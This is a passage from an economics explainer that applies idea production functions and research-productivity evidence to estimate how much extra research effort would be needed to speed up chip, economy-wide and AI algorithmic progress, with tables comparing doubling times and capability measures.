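Part of the decline may also come from duplicated work. Teams working on the same problem may make the same discovery, so doubling the researchers less than doubles the useful work. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by replacing $S$ with $S^{0.75}$, so that twice as many researchers do 1.7 times as much. Research productivity for Moore's law then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, or about 9-fold over the whole period. For the economy, it falls by 4.1% a year. It now rises slightly for cancer research measured by publications, but it still falls in nearly every other case.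 Nobody knows the right exponent, and it may differ between a sudden increase in research and a gradual one.

### Ideas or markets

The economy-wide result depends on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. US TFP fell about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. TFP also misses most of the value of free services such as search engines and Wikipedia.

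These defects are real, but the gap is very large. For US research productivity to have stayed constant, true TFP growth in the 2000s would have to be 41 times the measured rate, or about 40% a year. Guzey and colleagues suggest that a professional earning $200,000 might give up half of it to keep the internet. If everyone valued it that highly, the internet would have added 2.3 percentage points to annual growth over thirty years. That would reduce the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to about 12-fold.

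*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), a newer challenge, separates the invention of ideas from their use. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D increased, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. This evidence suggests that research is as productive as it used to be and that something else is slowing growth.

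Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Patents per unit of R&D at the average firm rose 50% after 1977, but the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled relative to R&D. The article attributes slower productivity growth to markets in which productive firms no longer take enough business from less productive ones.

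The amount of invention that a patent represents can also change. Companies may have become more willing to patent minor improvements, which would raise the patent count without any increase in research productivity. The measure of breakthroughs partly addresses this problem. But Asterisk also reports that the average patent now adds less to a company's stock-market value. It presents this as evidence of failing markets, though it could equally mean that the average patent contains a less valuable idea.

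Weak competition could explain slow TFP growth, and farmers' reluctance to buy new seeds could explain slow growth in yields. Neither explanation works well for chips, because the number of transistors on the most advanced processor reflects technical achievement and doesn't depend much on how quickly other firms adopt the technology. Fort and colleagues therefore weaken the economy-wide result more than the one for Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge other possible causes, including research that companies do mainly to protect their market position and a decline in basic research.

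### What this implies for AI

Part of any research labour that AI adds will go into keeping progress from slowing. In the chip industry, an 18-fold increase in research effort over 43 years did not raise the growth rate. If all the extra researchers had arrived in 1971, progress would probably have sped up for a time, because they would have started on the easier problems of that year. Instead, they arrived gradually, while the transistor count was rising three-million-fold.

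How long such a speed-up lasts depends on why research productivity falls. If problems get harder as a technology advances, faster progress brings the harder problems sooner. At ten times the normal pace, research productivity in the US economy would halve every 1.3 years instead of every 13, so research effort would have to double every 1.3 years to maintain that pace.

The historical ratio can't show how strongly growth responds to extra effort. Research productivity would fall in the same way if research had no influence on growth and companies spent more on it only because they were getting richer. Estimating the response requires both a model of how effort produces ideas and evidence from outside the ratio.

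*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation, compares what the competing explanations imply for AI. If low research productivity is the main constraint, millions of AI researchers are what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce many new ideas without necessarily causing a productivity boom, because the obstacles to using those ideas would remain.

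AI also makes research effort harder to measure. Suppose an AI system does for $1,000 the work of a researcher who earns $100,000. Dividing AI spending by the human wage would count this work as a hundredth of a researcher, so research productivity would appear to rise sharply. To measure research effort, economists will need to divide AI spending by a separate price for AI research work.

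## Turning research effort into a rate of progress

Economists link research effort to progress with an equation called the idea production function. Its usual form is

$$\dot A = a\,S^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is its increase per year, $S$ is research effort and $a$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the output of new ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas in a year. If it is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's discoveries. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their main value, partly because their measure of effort already allows for differences in talent. The exponent could exceed 1 if researchers make one another more productive.

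The exponent $\phi$ measures how existing technology affects the search for new technology. It is positive if past ideas help, as when engineers use computers to design better computers, and negative if they hinder, either because researchers have used up the easy discoveries or because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = a\,S^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$$

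When $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, past ideas help researchers, but a given percentage improvement still gets harder. This is the case for chips. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than a researcher did in 1971, as DeLong's objection implies, but those transistors are a smaller percentage of the current total.

### From Romer's model to Jones's

If $\phi$ is exactly 1, $A$ disappears from the right-hand side and the growth rate depends only on research effort. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989; journal version 1990) presents the best-known model of this kind. In it, the stock of human capital determines the growth rate, so a larger research workforce makes growth permanently faster.

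Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that data from industrialized economies contradict this prediction, because research had expanded enormously without raising the growth rate. His modified model has $\phi$ below 1, so a constant research workforce makes slower and slower percentage progress, and steady growth requires a growing workforce. In this kind of model, called semi-endogenous growth, research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which ultimately limits how fast the number of researchers can grow.

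If $\phi$ is above 1, even a constant research workforce makes progress at an accelerating rate. Starting from a growth rate of $g_0$, technology becomes infinite after

$$T = \frac{1}{(\phi-1)\,g_0}$$

years. With $\phi = 1.5$ and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes a century.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from Jones's equation to study whether AI can speed up its own development. They describe $\phi = 1$ as a knife-edge, because growth fades without extra effort if $\phi$ is even slightly below 1 and accelerates if it is even slightly above. They note that evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors puts $\phi$ well below 1.

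### Steady growth needs growing effort

For the growth rate to stay constant, $S^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{1-\phi}$. The first grows at $\lambda g_S$ and the second at $(1-\phi)g_A$, where $g_S$ is the growth rate of effort. Setting them equal gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\,g_S$$

The ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is the return to research. For Moore's law, growth of 35% a year from research effort growing 6.8% a year gives a return of about 5, which implies $\phi = 0.8$ if $\lambda = 1$. For the US economy, the usual round values are $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, which give a return of one third.

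Steady growth in the past may not be sustainable. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, points out that rising research intensity should have given the United States a period of unusually fast growth, yet its income has stayed close to a steady trend. A country can increase research effort for a long time by moving more people into research, but the share of people doing research can't rise forever. If research effort grew only as fast as the US population did in the 2010s (0.7% a year), a return of one third would give TFP growth of 0.23% a year.

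Now suppose effort jumps by a factor $m$ and then resumes its old growth rate. The growth rate of technology at first rises by a factor of $m^{\lambda}$. But faster progress also brings harder problems sooner, so growth returns towards its old rate. After $t$ years,

$$\text{speed-up factor} = \frac{1}{1-\left(1-m^{-\lambda}\right)e^{-\lambda g_S t}}$$

The table shows the effect of a tenfold jump. For the economy, the table uses 1.25% a year as normal TFP growth, so research effort normally grows 3.75% a year.

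| Time after a tenfold jump in effort | Moore's law, $\lambda = 1$ | Moore's law, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Economy, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 year | 6.3 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 years | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 20 years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Years of normal progress made in the first decade | 35 | 24 | 46 |

Even if a tenfold jump in effort makes progress ten times as fast on the first day, it produces less than half a century of progress in the first decade. But chip technology would end up permanently 34 years ahead of its old schedule, because effort would always be at the level otherwise reached 34 years later. The economy would end up 61 years ahead.

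*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) also finds that more research changes the level of output and the path towards it, but not the long-run growth rate. Its model adds physical capital, research spending and ideas that become obsolete. In this model, the return to steady growth need not be smooth. If existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, a surge in knowledge can leave researchers unable to replace ideas as they become obsolete. Knowledge then falls below trend, discovery gets easier again, and the cycle can repeat. The paper presents the parameter values behind its more complicated cycles as a theoretical stress test, so there is no reason to expect such swings after an AI-driven jump. However, the smooth decline in the table depends on using the simpler equation.

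### A century of Moore's law in a decade

A tenfold speed-up of Moore's law means growth at a continuous rate of 350% a year for ten years. At the start, the technology is no better than before, so all the extra growth must come from effort. With $\lambda = 1$, effort must jump tenfold at once.

Keeping up the new pace then takes effort growth of 68% a year, which is ten times the old 6.8%. Over ten years this multiplies effort by $e^{6.8}$, or about 900. Together with the initial jump, research effort ends the decade about 9,000 times as large as it began. (Rounding the return to exactly 5 would raise the 900 to about 1,100.)

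The same result follows from the research that a normal century requires. Effort that grows at 6.8% a year also increases 900-fold over a century. With $\lambda = 1$, completing each stage in a tenth of the time takes ten times the stage's normal workforce, including at the last stage, and the total number of researcher-years is the same as in a normal century.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, effort has to jump 100-fold to make progress ten times as fast, because the square root of 100 is 10. To match the historical return of 5, $\phi$ must now be 0.9. Effort growth of 68% a year is still enough to sustain that pace, so effort again grows 900-fold after the jump and ends up 90,000 times as large as it began. The decade now requires ten times as many researcher-years as the century would have.

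The same calculation gives a smaller requirement for TFP, where ten times normal growth is 12.5% a year. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, research effort must jump tenfold and then grow 37.5% a year, which is about 43-fold growth over the decade.

| Case | Return to research | Jump at the start | Growth in effort afterwards | Total rise in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, $\lambda = 1$, $\phi = 0.8$ | 5 | 10-fold | 900-fold | 9,000-fold |
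| Moore's law, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\phi = 0.9$ | 5 | 100-fold | 900-fold | 90,000-fold |
| TFP, $\lambda = 1$, $\phi = -2$ | 1/3 | 10-fold | 43-fold | 425-fold |

The economy needs less extra effort than chips do, even though its return to research is much lower. This is because the requirement depends on how fast effort was growing before, and chip research was growing faster. The requirement is also sensitive to the assumed normal rate of TFP growth. If that is 1.5% a year instead of 1.25%, the total rises from 425-fold to 900-fold.

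Research effort is unlikely to jump tenfold overnight. If chip research began growing ten times as fast, without an initial jump, it would rise 900-fold over the decade and yield roughly 66 years of progress. Most of this progress would come in the second half, since the speed-up factor would take over three years to reach 5. Fitting a century of progress into the decade through smooth growth alone would require effort to rise about 12,000-fold, doubling every nine months.

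### Why the exponents are hard to measure

In the steady-state equation, $\lambda$ and $1-\phi$ appear only as a ratio, so chip data that fit $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0.8$ fit $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.9$, or $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\phi = 0.95$, equally well. These pairs imply the same progress as long as effort keeps growing 6.8% a year, but they require initial jumps of 10-fold, 100-fold and 10,000-fold, respectively. A longer record of steady growth wouldn't help distinguish them.

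To estimate $\lambda$ and $\phi$ separately, researchers need a case where research effort changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects. They could estimate $\lambda$ from the immediate change in growth, and the speed at which that change faded would help them estimate $\phi$. Such cases are rare, and delays between research and its results make them hard to interpret.

Even if we assume $\lambda = 1$, $\phi$ varies widely between fields. The following values come from the working paper by Bloom and colleagues. The last column shows how much better the technology would eventually be if research effort were twice as large at every date. Where a cell has two figures, they again reflect two definitions of the relevant research.

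| Field | $\phi$, if $\lambda = 1$ | Eventual gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.8 | 32-fold |
| Sales of listed firms | −0.1 | 88% |
| US economy (TFP) | −2.4 | 23% |
| Soybean yield | −2.8 and −5.3 | 20% and 12% |
| Wheat yield | −2.7 and −5.8 | 21% and 11% |
| Corn yield | −3.5 and −6.2 | 17% and 10% |
| Cotton yield | 1.9 and −1.5 | no limit and 32% |

Estimates for cotton show how much can depend on which research is counted. Under one definition, $\phi$ is 1.9, and cotton yields would become infinite in about 80 years even with no increase in research. Under the other, cotton looks much like the rest of agriculture. The value of 1.9 is more likely a sign of poor measurement than of future explosive growth in yields.

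Chips have the highest credible estimate of $\phi$, although their research productivity has fallen faster than that of the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues explain that each doubling of chip technology has made new ideas harder to find by a relatively small amount, but the industry has doubled the technology many times. Strong demand for better chips paid for a very rapid increase in research.

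The return on research also depends on the units used to measure progress. Suppose a chip's usefulness rises with the square root of its transistor count. The same research then makes usefulness grow half as fast as transistor count, which cuts the return from 5 to 2.5 and lowers $\phi$ from 0.8 to 0.6. The effort needed for a tenfold speed-up stays the same, because the old and new growth rates both halve. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the return for transistors to technology in general, but the effort calculation for chips doesn't depend on what a transistor is worth.

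The economy-wide value has further problems. US research effort grew 4.3% a year and TFP about 1.5%, so the steady-state equation gives $\phi = -1.9$. But TFP growth fell by nearly half over the period, so the economy was not in a steady state. Allowing for the slowdown gives the −2.4 in the table, and −2 is a round figure between the two. If official statistics understate TFP growth by one percentage point a year, the steady-state value rises to −0.7.

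### From slow growth in effort to very fast growth

Most of the evidence comes from periods when research grew by a few percent a year. Chip research rose 18-fold in 43 years, but achieving a century of Moore's law in a decade requires it to rise 9,000-fold in ten years. Using the same exponents for both cases assumes that the relation between research effort and the rate of progress holds far outside the range of the data.

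A $\lambda$ of 1 probably doesn't hold for sudden jumps in research effort. Bloom and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. If an industry doubled its research within a year, it would have to hire less talented people and put many of them on problems that others were already studying. Over several decades, it could train more researchers and open new lines of work. A $\lambda$ of 1 could therefore be right for the past but much too high for the first year of an AI boom.

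The equation also leaves out the time that research takes. At ten times the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts would double every 2.4 months, but a silicon wafer spends roughly three months in a modern chip factory. Engineers would have to design the next generation before testing the current one. Crop breeders face a similar problem, since many of their experiments last a growing season. Simulation could replace some of these tests, though probably not all.

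In the past, research staff and their laboratories have usually expanded together. AI might greatly increase the amount of thinking without a similar increase in experiments. The measured return applies when both grow together, so progress would respond less if only one did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let the exponents change as research expands. AI research, for example, could run short of computing power for experiments, which could end a period of accelerating growth even if researchers still had new ideas.

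Progress could also be faster than the historical exponents imply. Copies of an AI system can share results immediately and divide up the work, which might reduce duplication. They could also read far more of the existing research than any person, so the growing amount to learn would hold them back less. It is unclear whether these gains would outweigh the shortages and delays, but in fields that depend on slow physical experiments, the delays seem more likely to outweigh the gains.

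### Putting automation into the equation

So far, effort has been a single quantity, as if an AI system were simply another researcher. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead divide research into many tasks and let machines take them over. They see this as the continuation of a long process, in which machines already sequence genomes, search libraries and solve equations. Their idea production function is

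$$\dot A = A^{\phi}\,F(BK,\,CS)$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines, $S$ is the number of human researchers, and $B$ and $C$ depend on the share of tasks that machines do. The function $F$ combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, a number that says how easily one task can replace another. The main case has $\sigma$ below 1, which makes every task essential.

Once machines are plentiful, the tasks left to people limit progress, and the equation becomes approximately

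$$\dot A = A^{\phi}\,C\,S, \qquad C = (1-b)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $b$ is the automated share of tasks. Automation helps because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks, $C$ is 4, so each researcher achieves as much as four did before any automation.

Automating a fixed set of tasks has the same effect as a one-off jump in effort. It raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, as long as $\phi$ and $\sigma$ are both below 1. For a lasting effect, automation has to continue. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. $C$ then grows at a constant rate, $g_C$, and long-run growth is

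$$g_A = \frac{g_C + g_S}{1-\phi}$$

Technology can now keep growing even if the number of researchers doesn't, because the same people are spread over fewer and fewer tasks.

A century of TFP growth in a decade would require a 425-fold rise in research effort. Ordinary growth in the number of researchers would supply about 1.5-fold, leaving about 290-fold for automation. With $\sigma = 0.5$, machines would have to go from doing none of the research tasks to about 94% of them by the end of the decade. If tasks could not replace one another ($\sigma = 0$), the share would be 99.7%. Both shares are lower bounds within this model, because they assume there are enough machines that the automated tasks never limit research.

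If machines take over every research task, people no longer limit progress. Output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output. In Aghion and colleagues' version where people still produce the goods, growth explodes if $\phi$ is above 0, which is much easier to meet than the condition that it be above 1. The economy-wide value of −2 does not meet even the easier condition. Aghion and colleagues argue that AI might overcome the limits of human learning, but that it would face the same shortage of undiscovered ideas if people had already found the easiest ones.

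Their model takes the pace of automation as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it depends on research. New ideas improve machines, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply, and automated research tasks help produce more ideas. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when. But if it is even approximately right, ordinary growth already depends on continual automation, and AI would have to automate tasks faster than earlier machines did to raise the growth rate.

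## Putting AI's own progress on the same scale

How much research effort AI can supply depends on how fast AI itself improves, and people often describe that speed as a multiple of Moore's law. OpenAI made the best-known comparison in 2018. It reported, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, which OpenAI took to mean a doubling every 18 months, would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

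A doubling every 3.4 months is a continuous growth rate of about 240% a year, seven times that of Moore's law. But unlike a transistor count, the computing power used in a training run also depends on how many chips the developer buys and how long it runs them, so it can grow without any advance in technology.

If computation per dollar had doubled every 18 months, better chips would explain a 12-fold increase, and other causes would have to explain the remaining factor of 25,000. Some of that was technical progress not included in general chip trends, such as processors designed for neural networks. Much of the rest was spending on more chips and longer training runs.

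### Separating chips, spending and algorithms

The effective computing power of a training run is the computation that each dollar buys, times the dollars spent, times algorithmic efficiency, so the continuous growth rates of the three add up:

$$g_{effective} = g_{chips} + g_{spending} + g_A$$

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and note that data since 2024 are scarce. The table assumes 4.5-fold yearly growth, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, and a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. "Spending" here means all growth in training computing power that is not due to cheaper computation.

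| Component | Growth per year | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 26% | 2.6 years |
| Spending, including longer runs | 3.5-fold | 124% | 6.7 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 110% | 7.6 months |
| Effective computing power | 13.5-fold | 260% | 3.2 months |

Cheaper computation accounts for 10% of the total growth rate, higher spending for 48% and better algorithms for 42%. Cheaper computation is the component most like Moore's law, but it is improving more slowly than Moore's law.

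Growth in spending has probably slowed. In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, its researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman said training computing power was growing about fivefold a year and discussed why that rate might fall. Part of the growth came from training models for longer, and without that it would be between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Developers have reasons not to keep lengthening their training runs. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and a very long run delays the finished product.

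The world's stock of AI chips also limits the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the stock's total computing power, a doubling every seven months. More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026) report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at this pace, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year too, because a stock can't grow faster than its additions indefinitely.

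### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the best candidate for a measure of ideas alone, but researchers can't observe it directly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from hundreds of past models. The study related each model's errors in predicting text to its size, training data and date, and credited algorithms with the improvement that size and data did not explain. Economists calculate TFP in much the same way. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

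That method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given date. If the developers with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, the estimate can fail to separate their effects. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, discusses this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and accepts that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

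Another approach is to fix a level of capability and track the model that reaches it with the least computing power. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a line at each of several levels and averages them. Such lines are often fitted to only a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing power. As Ho points out, a line through those two models implies a $5^{12}$-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold.

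Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike his earlier estimate, it covers post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Little public data exists on how much computing power that stage uses, and he says his guess could change from day to day.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments instead for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient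 at reaching a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the large models of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better division of computing power between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTMs they trained.

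The table converts the main estimates to doubling times to compare them with the two years of Moore's law. The range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The table also includes a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Cunningham and colleagues report its result as 3.5-fold, while Epoch AI reports it as threefold.

| Estimate | Method | Improvement per year | Doubling time | Growth rate divided by that of Moore's law |
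|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Experiments | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 2.7-fold, usually rounded to 3 | 8.4 months | 2.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 3.6 |
| Ho's 2026 guess | Judgement from several estimates | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 6.6 |
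| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60-fold | 2 months | 12 |

The fastest growth rate in the table is ten times the slowest. The slowest is still slightly faster than Moore's law, but Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that for very small training runs, of $10^{16}$ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for Moore's law.

Two simpler records fall within the range. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 44-fold fall from 2012 to 2019, or 1.7-fold a year, in the computing power needed to match an early image-recognition system. Threefold a year is a reasonable central figure for the main stage of training, though progress may well be faster when post-training is included.

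Part of this progress depends on continued spending. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more computing power than the one before. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of a slightly simpler Transformer, so the growth rate relative to that model is zero. Transistor counts, unlike these growth rates, don't depend on the choice of a reference.

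Better data complicates the measure further. Ho thinks most of the measured progress may come from data rather than algorithms, and developers now spend billions of dollars on data. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computing power. Efficiency estimates usually count only the computing power used to train the small model, though it could not have learned this way without the large one.

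### Dividing AI progress by research effort

The return to research for chips was about 5. Calculating the same figure for AI requires a growth rate for research effort that includes computing power as well as people, because experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

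They weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

$$g_R = S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E$$

Here $L$ is staff, $E$ is computing power for experiments, and $S_L$ and $S_E$ are their shares. The full version adds the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers, for which they have no spending data. Staff at the leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year. If computing power for experiments has grown as fast as the chip stock, it has grown 3.3-fold a year. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, by one estimate. With that as the staff share, research effort grows at a continuously compounded rate of 103% to 116% a year, or roughly threefold.

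With threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, the return to research is therefore about 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. The next table shows how this return changes with the efficiency estimate.

| Technology | Growth rate per year | Growth in research effort per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | 5 |
| AI algorithms, 1.5-fold a year | 41% | 110% | 0.4 |
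| AI algorithms, 3-fold a year | 110% | 110% | 1 |
| AI algorithms, 10-fold a year | 230% | 110% | 2.1 |
| AI algorithms, 60-fold a year | 409% | 110% | 3.7 |

None of the estimates gives a return as high as that for chips. To match it, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 240-fold a year. If AI research effort had grown only as fast as chip research effort, a return of 1 would mean that efficiency grew 6.8% a year and doubled once a decade. AI algorithms have improved faster than chips because the effort behind them has grown about 16 times as fast.

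The two returns aren't strictly comparable, since a doubling of algorithmic efficiency may be worth more or less than a doubling of the transistor count. The methods also differ. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages, which for AI would mean counting computing power by its cost rather than its performance. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, its cost has grown more slowly than its performance, so this method would raise the AI return from 1 to between 1.1 and 1.3.

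A bigger problem is that the threefold estimate comes mostly from models released between 2012 and 2023, whereas the figures for staff and chips describe more recent years. If effort used to grow more slowly, the return in the earlier period was higher than 1. The formula also assumes steady growth in both series. After effort starts growing faster, progress takes time to catch up, so the ratio is temporarily too low.

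The dependence on scale has the opposite effect. If larger training runs produced some of the measured efficiency gains, crediting all of them to research overstates the return. Staff counts are uncertain too, because they include people who don't do research. A return of 1 is a sensible middle estimate, but Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold progress would imply a return anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6.

### Capability scores and task lengths

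The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks capability itself rather than the cost of reaching it. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, so Epoch AI can compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. The scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by 11 November. Extending the trend from GPT-5 gives about 167 or 168 for that date, so the new model is roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

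One high score is weak evidence that progress has sped up again. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models are often three to five points wide, and Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the organisation has revised its statistical method. Scores also depend on which tests are used. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering.

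The index can't be expressed as a multiple of Moore's law because its units are arbitrary, so any growth rate calculated from it depends on the choice of scale. A rise of 14 points from 150 looks like 9% growth, but if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same improvement would look like 28%. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as $e^{ECI}$, a choice that doesn't affect their results but makes 14 points a 1.2 million-fold increase.

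Converting points into computing power gives a more meaningful figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points when training computing power increases by a factor of $e$ (2.72). At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to 8.6-fold growth in effective computing power, about what we'd expect if algorithmic efficiency and training computing power each grew threefold. This check is rough because the 6.5-point estimate comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

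METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that does have natural units, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later gave a figure of roughly four months. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the latest models may be beyond the range of the test.

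A doubling every four months is six times the growth rate of Moore's law, but a model with twice the horizon doesn't contain twice as much technology. Moving from 8-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks may be harder or easier than moving from 4 minutes to 8. If a system learned to divide any long project into short, checkable steps, its horizon might rise enormously after one modest improvement. Ho suggests measuring capability by the logarithm of the horizon, which would turn the horizon's exponential growth into linear growth.

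Both measures are more useful for comparing AI progress with its own past. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began rising 1.9 times as fast in April 2024 and that METR's horizon began growing 1.4 times as fast that October. The most likely causes are reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. AI tools probably contributed little, since early 2025 estimates of how much they sped up engineers were not clearly above zero.

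In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another common measure, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The flat period includes the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index, so the two measures show fast progress at different times. Prediction error also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. Because some of any text is unpredictable, the error can't fall below some minimum, so it can't keep halving the way transistor counts have kept doubling.

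## Measuring how much AI speeds up research today

Capability scores and time horizons show how AI systems perform on tests, but not how much using AI speeds up a research project. To find out, researchers have measured the time people save on a task, the amount of work they produce, the products they finish, the discoveries they make and the rate at which a technology improves. A speed-up factor compares rates of improvement, but few outsiders have had the data to study them, and many things besides AI affect them. Most of the good evidence therefore concerns time saved and work produced, which are much less direct measures of progress.

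### From faster tasks to faster projects

A researcher who does one task ten times as fast doesn't finish the whole project ten times as fast. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and Amdahl's law applies to any work that has several parts. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

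If half of a 40-hour job becomes ten times as fast, that half takes 2 hours and the other half still takes 20, so the whole job is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the job would be only twice as fast.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Overall speed-up if that share is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
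| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
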